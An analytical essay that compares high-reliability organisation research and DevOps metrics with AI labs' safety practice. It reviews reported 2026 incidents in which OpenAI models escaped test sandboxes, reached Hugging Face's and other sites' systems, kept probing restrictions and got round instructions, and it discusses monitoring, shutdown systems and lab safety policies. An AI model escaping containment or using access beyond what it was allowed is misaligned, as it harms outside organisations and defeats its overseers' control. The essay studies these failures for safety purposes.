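Some organisations seem to combine speed with safety. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that ran hazardous operations but almost never had a serious accident. The group called them high-reliability organisations. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini brought the findings together in 1991, using fieldwork on two US Navy aircraft carriers and in air traffic control and electricity grid management.

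On a busy aircraft carrier, planes land about a minute apart on a deck crowded with fuel, weapons and people. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts were struck that a young and inexperienced crew did this so well. Half the officers left each year, and the crew had to rebuild its working methods about every 18 months. Electricity grids and air traffic control rely instead on long training and stable teams.

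La Porte and Consolini explained this partly by how authority shifted. In quiet periods the crew followed the ordinary chain of command. When the tempo rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The crew also had rehearsed roles for emergencies. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) lists the other conditions the Berkeley group considered important: technical expertise, stable technical processes, a high priority on safety, attention to problems and a habit of learning from them.

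The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) points out that an outsider could look for such habits before anything goes wrong. It is less certain whether the habits cause the good safety record. The Berkeley group chose organisations because they were safe, so it can't say how many others had the same habits and still had disasters. Accident investigators start with organisations that had disasters, so they can't say how many others had the same failings and stayed safe.

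### Perrow's and Sagan's objections

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some accidents would happen however good the organisation was. His theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and in *Accidents, Normal* he limits it to complex and tightly coupled systems. Complexity means that parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Backup equipment can make matters worse, because it adds parts that can interact and encourages people to take risks.

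In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views against the US military's handling of nuclear weapons. This case should have favoured the Berkeley group's view, because the military had money, discipline and a strong incentive to avoid accidents, and there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. But Sagan found a long series of near-accidents in the archives.

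During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so pilots heard the signal to take off and headed for the runway in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. An officer drove out to stop them. In 1968, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near a missile warning station in Greenland. It had been circling there so that commanders would know if an attack had silenced the station, but if it had crashed into the station, they could have mistaken the accident for an attack.

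In both cases, a safeguard created a danger that its designers hadn't considered. Sagan also found that commanders wanted their forces ready to launch as well as safe. Units also had reasons to play down their mistakes, he found, which made it harder to learn from those mistakes.

Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near-accidents could show either how lucky the military was or how well its defences worked. They also criticise Perrow's classification, which puts aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous group despite their good records, and manufacturing in a safer one despite the many accidents at refineries and chemical plants. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, adds that the theory covers very few accidents and defines its terms poorly. He thought that when supporters later added power and competing interests to the theory, they replaced it instead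 of extending it. For a company in a race, though, asking whose interests prevail seems more useful than applying the original theory.

Leveson and colleagues' most practical point is that engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The aircraft carriers, which the Berkeley group studied in peacetime, also worked quickly but had slack, because they could delay planes or send them elsewhere.

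### Which conditions a racing company could meet

| Condition | Carriers and air traffic control | An AI company racing rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise | Long training or constant drills | Yes |
| Stable process | The same task thousands of times | No, because models and methods change within months |
| Authority to stop work | Even junior staff have it | Possible, if managers accept the delays |
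| Attention to small failures | Staff report and study near misses | Possible, with automatic logs |
| Slack | Wide spacing, and the option to delay | Possible, but it gives rivals time |

Expertise is the easiest condition for an AI lab to meet, and stability is much harder. An aircraft carrier's crew changes constantly, but newcomers can learn from old mistakes because landings change little from year to year. At an AI lab, last year's lessons may not apply to a more capable model, even if the same engineers are still there.

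How easily an organisation can delay work for safety depends on who bears the consequences. When an air traffic controller holds a flight on the ground, the airline loses money, but no rival controller can take the traffic. A lab that holds back a training run may fall behind its rivals, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, and good habits among its staff don't change that. Its leaders could still accept that risk, and a rule that applied to all labs would make it easier to do so.

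Automatic logs could make failures harder to hide, but they also make incident counts harder to compare. Rose mentions that reports of near-collisions increased in the mid-1980s, when air traffic control adopted software that recorded every breach of the minimum distance between aircraft. The increase may not mean that breaches became more common. Ranking AI labs by reported incidents could therefore penalise the ones with the best monitoring.

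### Software teams that release every day

AI engineers are more likely to have heard of DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google research programme that surveys software teams every year. It asks how often a team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how many changes cause a failure, and how quickly the team recovers. For years its main finding has been that speed and stability tend to go together. The 2024 survey sorted teams into four groups:

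| Group in 2024 | Typical release frequency | Changes that fail | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Whenever needed, often several times a day | 5% | Under an hour |
| High | Daily to weekly | 20% | Under a day |
| Medium | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Under a day |
| Low | Monthly to every six months | 40% | A week to a month |

The medium group is an exception to the pattern, with fewer failures than the faster high group. The general association still makes sense, because a team that releases one small change at a time can find the cause of a failure more easily than a team that releases a hundred together. Automatic tests also make releases quicker and safer. However, teams report their own figures, and a skilled team may be fast and stable for reasons that a weaker one couldn't copy.

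Containment differs because some failures can't be undone. Suppose an elite team releases every working day, or 250 times a year, and 5% of its releases fail. It has about 12 failures a year, while a slow team that releases monthly and fails 40% of the time has about five. The elite team is still better off because it repairs each failure within an hour. But if each failure meant that someone had copied a model's weights, nobody could repair it, and the elite team would be worse off despite its lower failure rate.

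DORA also counts only failures that somebody notices, and a sandbox escape is easier to miss than a crashed website. A large training run can't easily be split into small changes, although engineers could update its sandbox and monitoring in small steps.

DORA's 2024 survey of software teams found that a 25% increase in a team's use of AI was associated with a 7.2% fall in stability and a 1.5% fall in the amount delivered. In the 2025 survey, teams that used more AI delivered faster, but their releases were still less stable.

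### Arguments about AI companies

Researchers have begun to argue over how much of this history applies to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that races to the bottom on safety have been very common, for example in mining and meatpacking, but they think such races end once regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Their best AI example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Uber sold its self-driving unit after a fatal crash, and Cruise lost its California licence and later shut down its robotaxi business.

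Four or five companies are too few to establish much, and Waymo also had a rich parent company. The example still fits the rest of the evidence, because a regulator could take away Cruise's permission to drive and the public could see the crashes. By contrast, a containment failure during training happens in private, and no lab needs a licence to train a model. Other critics doubt that caution will hold even where the public can see the risks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in 2025 that professionals such as doctors and lawyers had started using chatbots for serious work without waiting for approval.

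Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology draws on Leveson's engineering tradition. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he argues that that year's *International AI Safety Report* treated safety too much as a property of models, when accidents also depend on the organisations that build and use them. Under his approach, a lab would examine who can overrule a safety engineer, and how a launch date affects that decision, as closely as it examines the sandbox. The proposal is sensible, but the examiner would have to be someone who doesn't lose from a delay.

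## OpenAI's containment failures and training pauses in 2026

Outsiders can rarely tell who at an AI lab can overrule a safety engineer, because labs seldom publish how their staff reached a decision. OpenAI has been more open than usual about two containment failures in 2026, publishing dates and some of what its staff knew and decided. Journalists and outside researchers have added information it left out, but OpenAI still wrote most of the record, which covers only a few months.

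### The warnings before 19 July

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and reached other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal-only research model. The table combines that account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's longer technical report.

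| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw models reach the internet without permission | The warning did not shape the later response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the models | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The models' activity knocked out a shared internal service | The security team opened an incident and repaired the service |
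| By 8 July | The service was working again | Staff resumed the evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion | OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own models |
| 19 July | A second security alert flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping the evaluation and investigating |
| 20–21 July | Investigators linked the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and then the public |

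The first unauthorised internet access in OpenAI's timeline was on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that led to the discovery. Staff reacted to some of what they saw in between, but treated it as a series of separate problems. On 5 July the security team repaired a broken service and closed the gaps it knew about. The leaders of that response did not grasp the significance of what another team had seen in late May.

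Rasmussen described a similar problem in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where people in different departments each saw part of the danger, but at OpenAI somebody already had the missing information. This problem should be easier to fix than a danger nobody has noticed, because the company mainly needs to pass warnings on.

The decision of 27 June is harder to judge. The security tool had worked and people had traced the alert to its source, but they concluded that the test could continue. They may have made a reasonable decision on limited information, or they may have become used to models testing their restrictions, as Vaughan's theory would predict. Notes from that day might show which, but OpenAI's summary gives no reasons for the decision.

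OpenAI also describes its mistake in two ways. The technical report, as quoted by Axios, says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary OpenAI published the same day says they "should have".

### Monitoring that left out the test

OpenAI already monitored many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and most of its staff's use of coding models. Its monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The monitors were not running on the evaluations that went wrong in July.

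Those evaluations also lacked the instructions and filters that restrain models in OpenAI's products. The company left them out because it wanted to find out what its models could do, and filters would have hidden some of their abilities. As a result, the models had the fewest restraints when staff were asking them to break into software. When OpenAI later tested models with the standard ChatGPT set-up, it found that their tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

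The monitoring had never covered these tests, so it hadn't eroded. The sandbox's containment may have eroded, because the models inside had become better at finding flaws since OpenAI tested and approved it.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. This is probably too optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after the incident using what it had learned about that behaviour. An earlier warning would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they received an alert and let the evaluation continue.

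### The August pause

After the discovery, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that might have internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then considered each type of work separately.

OpenAI imposed a second restriction on 7 August, for a different reason. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.

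On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and said that its largest planned frontier run remained on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, more accurately described this as a pause in some aspects of training. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and engineers moved safety research into the new environments first.

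In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI presented the measures as part of a broader tightening for more capable models and denied that it was simply reacting to the breach. The reason for the measures affects how long they are likely to last. At drug companies, attention to safety faded as time passed since the last serious error, whereas a rule tied to a model's abilities should become stricter as models improve.

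The Astra restriction gives OpenAI's explanation some support, because it followed a test result rather than an accident. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls it the first model to do so. But the test result came less than three weeks after the company discovered the breach, when its leaders had strong reason to be cautious. A similar restriction after a year without a breach would be stronger evidence.

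OpenAI had also stopped a model's internal use earlier in 2026. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a model built to work for long periods kept probing its environment after encountering restrictions. The company withdrew access, added evaluations based on what had gone wrong and rebuilt part of its monitoring before allowing restricted use again. These fixes did not prevent a related problem in another model.

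### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September another internal research model escaped a restricted training environment, 63 days after the July alert and 33 days after OpenAI described its new safeguards. Monitoring worked much faster this time. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later.

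The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If this alert fell under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the run lasted about two hours longer than it should have. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. An automatic shutdown can make people less likely to check, so it needs to include confirmation that the model has stopped.

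In both failures, staff received an alert but the model kept running, so better detectors alone would not have solved either problem. People decided to let the model continue in June, and an automated system failed to stop it in September.

The second pause was broader than the August one. It covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI said it would resume after validating its fixes and doing more adversarial testing, in which people or models deliberately attack the safeguards. It also abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned to start a new one. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's November account.

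### Whether the largest run has resumed

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed frontier training without live internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the resumption included reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's most advanced models. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, explains that the models now work with a stored version of the web.

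It is unclear whether OpenAI has resumed its largest planned run. The company said on 26 August that the run was still on hold, and no later public statement seems to mention it specifically. The October announcement could include that run, but it would also be true if OpenAI had restarted only smaller frontier runs.

Counting from 18 August, the run lost at least 44 days if it restarted when the second pause ended on 1 October, and at least 109 days if it was still on hold on 5 December. The hold may therefore have delayed OpenAI's most ambitious work by much more than either pause did.

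### The price of monitoring and delay

OpenAI has not published what share of its total computing power its 20% monitoring overhead applies to, so anyone estimating the total overhead has to assume a share.

| Cost | Assumption | Share of a year's total |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A quarter of all computing power goes to monitored work | 5% of computing power |
| Monitoring | Half of all computing power goes to monitored work | 10% of computing power |
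| Pauses of 14 and 11 days | All research stops | 7% of working time |
| Pauses of 14 and 11 days | Half of all research stops | 3% of working time |

If output depends equally on computing power and time, the two lower figures together give a loss of about 8% in the first year, and the two higher figures about 16%. The second estimate is probably too high, because neither pause stopped all work. Outsiders would find even a 16% loss hard to detect, since the comparison of hundreds of University of California laboratories could only just have detected one that size.

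Monitoring will probably take up more computing power than the pauses in the long run, because it continues every day after a pause has ended. At the two assumed levels, a year of monitoring uses as much computing power as OpenAI would lose in 18 or 36 days of complete shutdown. If OpenAI has a year without an escape, it will lose nothing to pauses, and monitoring will look like the obvious place to save money.

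Much of the 25 days lost should be attributed to inadequate containment rather than to containment itself, because OpenAI stopped work after its containment had failed. The same applies to the training run it abandoned in September and the July research model, whose weights it quarantined. Monitoring the July evaluations would have increased their use of computing power by about 20%, but OpenAI would have saved far more than that if the monitoring had prevented the breach. The September escape limits this argument, because the monitoring worked and OpenAI still lost 11 days.

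Short interruptions delay training very little. A training run that staff stop for an hour every week loses 0.6% of its time, plus whatever it takes to restart. The company can therefore tolerate many false alarms without losing much machine time, although they may tire the people on call.

Some effects don't appear in the table. Engineers rebuilt the research environments, and OpenAI moved other staff to security and safety work and delayed Astra's release. Training on a stored copy of the web rules out tasks that need a live service, so some experiments may never happen. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't give a figure.

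Outsiders don't seem to have published a figure for the cost of the safeguards either. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions a hidden operational tax but doesn't measure it. The only large round number being cited is the $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He was asking for redress, not estimating what the safeguards cost.

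For every $1 billion a lab spends on computing in a year, monitoring would cost $50 million if it covered a quarter of the work and $100 million if it covered half. A payment like the one Delangue requested would make OpenAI bear more of the harm it causes to others, giving it a stronger reason to keep the monitoring. When OpenAI called for limits shared by all labs, it said its pause had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

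### Safeguards before and after

| Measure | Before the July incident | By November 2026 | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access in frontier training | Blocked for some tasks, with a route for installing software | No live access | Infrastructure |
| Monitoring | Many training runs and most internal coding, but not the July tests | All internal uses with tools | Infrastructure to detect, staff to investigate |
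| Stopping a model | On-call staff judged whether to stop | A central system stops output within 35 seconds of a decision | Infrastructure, and usually a person's decision |
| Escalating a warning | Weak, by OpenAI's own account | Clearer rules on who responds, stops work and approves a restart | Staff |
| Safety documents for a training run | Not part of the safeguards OpenAI described | Guidelines, with full safety cases as a goal | Staff |

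The ban on live internet access looks the most likely to last. It covers every frontier training run by default, so it doesn't depend on engineers remembering to apply it. At NASA, the redesigned booster joints outlasted the independence of the safety office for much the same reason. But the ban is easier to reverse than a joint design, because a few authorised people could make an exception, and researchers who need fresh data will have a reason to ask for one.

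The ban also has to withstand better models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, and that they found new ways through. It is better for OpenAI to learn this from its own tests than from another company's security team, but the result means that the isolation will need continual repair. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the July incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

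OpenAI's new stop system responds to what went wrong in September. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system connected to every research workload that runs a model. If it had existed on 20 September and the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a stop, the model would have stopped about 19 minutes after the escape instead of nearly three hours after it. The 35-second figure is counted from the decision to intervene, so it excludes any time people spend hesitating. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that training stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet.

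OpenAI also designed Control Room to stop the models' output if Control Room itself fails. This may be the most useful feature for keeping the safeguard working. Unlike a neglected sandbox, a broken Control Room stops research the same day, so researchers have their own reason to want it maintained. But if it breaks down often, they may ask for a way around it.

The measures that depend on staff are weaker. On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published its safety-case guidelines, which cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make full safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of ability.

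Such documents can make a team explain why it thinks a run is safe, so that someone else can find any flaws. They can also become a formality, and written procedures were the weakest part of the University of California's reforms. Their value at OpenAI will depend on whether anyone ever delays a run because of one.

### What outsiders have been able to check

In July Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's review would involve external advisers and be overseen by the company's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to investigate independently. This first outside inquiry was short. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of METR's summary, states that three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. It adds that, except where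 the post notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The inquiry's scope is a bigger limitation than its length. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Those dates cover the models' most important actions but few of the staff's decisions. They exclude the warning in late May, the decision to continue on 27 June, the response of 5 July and the discovery on 19 July. The investigators were also studying how the models behaved. Outsiders therefore still rely mostly on OpenAI's own explanation of why it missed its warnings.

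A more lasting arrangement began in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, discussions with employees, disputes and publication. This is an improvement on six days, and it could let outsiders examine measures that OpenAI otherwise only describes. Transluce had publicly reported in September that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US government website, so the company did not choose only friendly assessors. But OpenAI still grants the access, and the programme is a pilot.

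Outsiders have also found incidents themselves. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had stayed quiet about the episode for weeks. Two days later, Nolan (2026) reported further cases in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

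OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the wiki episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Within about three weeks it was publishing incident reports on its own website. In July it had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after making the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. The report on the September escape is better evidence of openness, because OpenAI published it within a week. Criticism over the wiki had probably made silence look riskier.

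Public authorities may learn more. Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena, which does not depend on OpenAI's voluntary cooperation. Other states have asked the company to preserve documents, and TechSpot reports a Senate investigation. At UCLA, the criminal inquiry found much more than the first safety investigation had.

Some critics think stronger safeguards are useful but don't address the cause of the failures. The newsletter thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing its long-running model earlier in the year and for describing the failures in detail. But it argued that the deeper fault was that models would get round their instructions whenever this helped them finish a task.

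OpenAI partly agrees. It found that training had sometimes rewarded models for the kind of behaviour behind the July incident, and it is now training them to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. The September escape gives the critics some support because it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its barriers and monitoring. But it is weak evidence against the new training, which OpenAI had only just begun and planned to expand in the replacement run.

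### How much a few months can show

OpenAI's reports of failure are more credible than its reports of success. The company has little reason to invent an automatic shutdown that didn't work, and its account of the late-May warning has made investigators' questions harder for it to answer. By contrast, nobody outside the company has published a test of the 35-second stop or confirmed that monitoring covers all internal uses that involve tools.

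An autumn without a major escape would not prove much either. OpenAI had two major escapes in the 117 days from 26 May to 20 September. If they continued to occur at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 65 days from 1 October to 5 December would be about 33%. The chance of none since 1 October would not fall below 5% until late March 2027. Counting smaller incidents too would raise the earlier rate and make a period without any incidents more informative, but only if OpenAI noticed and disclosed new ones.

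The record shows that OpenAI will stop valuable work after a serious failure and that it can build new safeguards within weeks. It can't show whether the company will maintain them when nothing has gone wrong, because at most about two months have passed since the last pause. At UCLA, lab-coat violations were still falling nearly four years after the fire, while investigators and prosecutors were watching closely.

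The monitoring overhead would be a good figure to follow. If it falls from 20% to 10% while the monitors cover the same work and catch as many planted attacks, OpenAI has made its containment more efficient. If it falls because the company has exempted some training runs, containment has weakened. Outsiders could tell which had happened if OpenAI published the overhead every year, along with the share of work it monitors and how many planted attacks the monitors catch.

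## Safety commitments and delays among competing AI labs

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed failures, but AI companies have also promised in advance to hold back models they could not yet contain. Anthropic made the first of these promises in 2023, and OpenAI followed within months. Both companies have since revised the documents that set out their promises. Comparing the versions shows what happened to the more demanding promises as models got close to triggering them.

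### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels modelled on biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. If models outgrew the safeguards, Anthropic would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

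Anthropic missed some small requirements in the first year of its safety policy. Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The three-day delay was minor, but the company then extended the interval between tests to six months, explaining that frequent testing had left too little time to improve the tests. That may well be true, but a company that simply no longer wanted to follow the three-month rule could have given the same explanation.

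The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists every revision up to July 2026. These are the main ones:

| Date | What Anthropic loosened | What it tightened or added | Its reason for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; no fixed safety margin in tests | A written case that each model is well short of dangerous abilities | Rushed tests were worse tests |
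| March 2025 | No promise to design the next level's tests in advance | New thresholds for weapons and AI research | Abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | – | Few employees could steal a model |
| February 2026 | No promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | One lab's pause could make the world less safe |
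| April 2026 | – | A trust that oversees the company can demand outside review | – |
| July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff see the full risk reports | Anthropic must disclose each redaction | The threshold was hard to define; some details were too sensitive |

Over three years, Anthropic mostly loosened what it had to do and tightened what it had to disclose.

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic applied its third-level security standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The timing was awkward because the company had removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by that standard eight days earlier. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people tricking the model into helping with weapons, and that theft by an employee added little to the risk. This argument has some merit, but an employee who copied the weights could give them to anyone.

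In the second and bigger change, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that reaching it was getting harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before it was seriously tested, at a time when such a test was becoming likely.

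Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. One commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers had concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything.

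That conclusion seems too strong, because Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons. An organisation that practised decoupling would have kept the promise on paper and ignored it. But the episode shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient, and that nobody outside the company can stop it.

### What the current policy requires

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits the company to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research, in two situations:

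- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is both the most dangerous situation and a fairly likely one. The company says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it doesn't promise to.

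Anthropic's other plans are public goals, which it explicitly distinguishes from hard commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met one of these goals almost three months early, by completing an automated system for finding ways round its biological-weapons safeguards. This is decent evidence that the goals influence what staff work on, but this one concerned misuse by customers and didn't require anyone to stop training a model.

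### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The second version, from April 2025, dropped the two lower ratings. A model with High capability now needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development too.

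The 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area where a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm what the rival had done. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any such change. The conditions are fairly strict, but they still tie OpenAI's minimum standard to its least careful competitor. If that competitor had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

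OpenAI's clause sets a requirement that the company may relax if a rival is careless. Anthropic's clause imposes no firm requirement to delay unless Anthropic is well ahead or all its rivals are careful. OpenAI's version gives more protection when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is usually the case.

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. This threshold has had one real test, in August 2026, when it led OpenAI to restrict Astra. The restriction is the best evidence from either company that a written threshold can change behaviour even at a real sacrifice. However, it covered only some of the work, and OpenAI's leaders decided which safeguards were enough.

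### METR's review of Anthropic

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta escaped internal testing environments in the summer of 2026. Some of the escaped models hacked into real systems.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. It argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment (bad aims that show up in all kinds of situations) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment had gone unnoticed, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The company is therefore relying mainly on its models being safe, and less on its ability to contain an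 unsafe one.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

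Protection that relies on a model's limited abilities shrinks with each new model, even if the company relaxes none of its rules. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving access to a reviewer that then reported this. Its own policy requires outside review only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, or when the company's trust asks for it.

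### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to use the delay to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He also called for new laws in the essay.

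Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic said it was also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the group included several of the most senior people working on capabilities, and that dozens of others had moved in earlier months. Anthropic also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

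Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and it limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company regards this wait as an experiment.

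Amodei says American AI labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead through a six-week delay like Anthropic's. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader with a narrow advantage takes fewer precautions, so the delay is mild evidence against the model's prediction. But OpenAI had also lost time that autumn, so Anthropic gave up less of its lead by waiting.

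The better a new model is at research, the more work Anthropic loses during the 14-day wait. If the new model makes research 20% faster, two more weeks with the old model lose about 2.3 days of work at the new speed. If it doubles the speed, they lose seven days. The loss will therefore grow as models improve, and Anthropic will be most tempted to shorten the wait when a new model is most powerful.

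Outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and was moving on to post-training as usual, in which case the delay would barely slow its work. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The evaluators Anthropic has brought in from METR, SecureBio and Accenture could also check, since they have what the company calls employee-like access.

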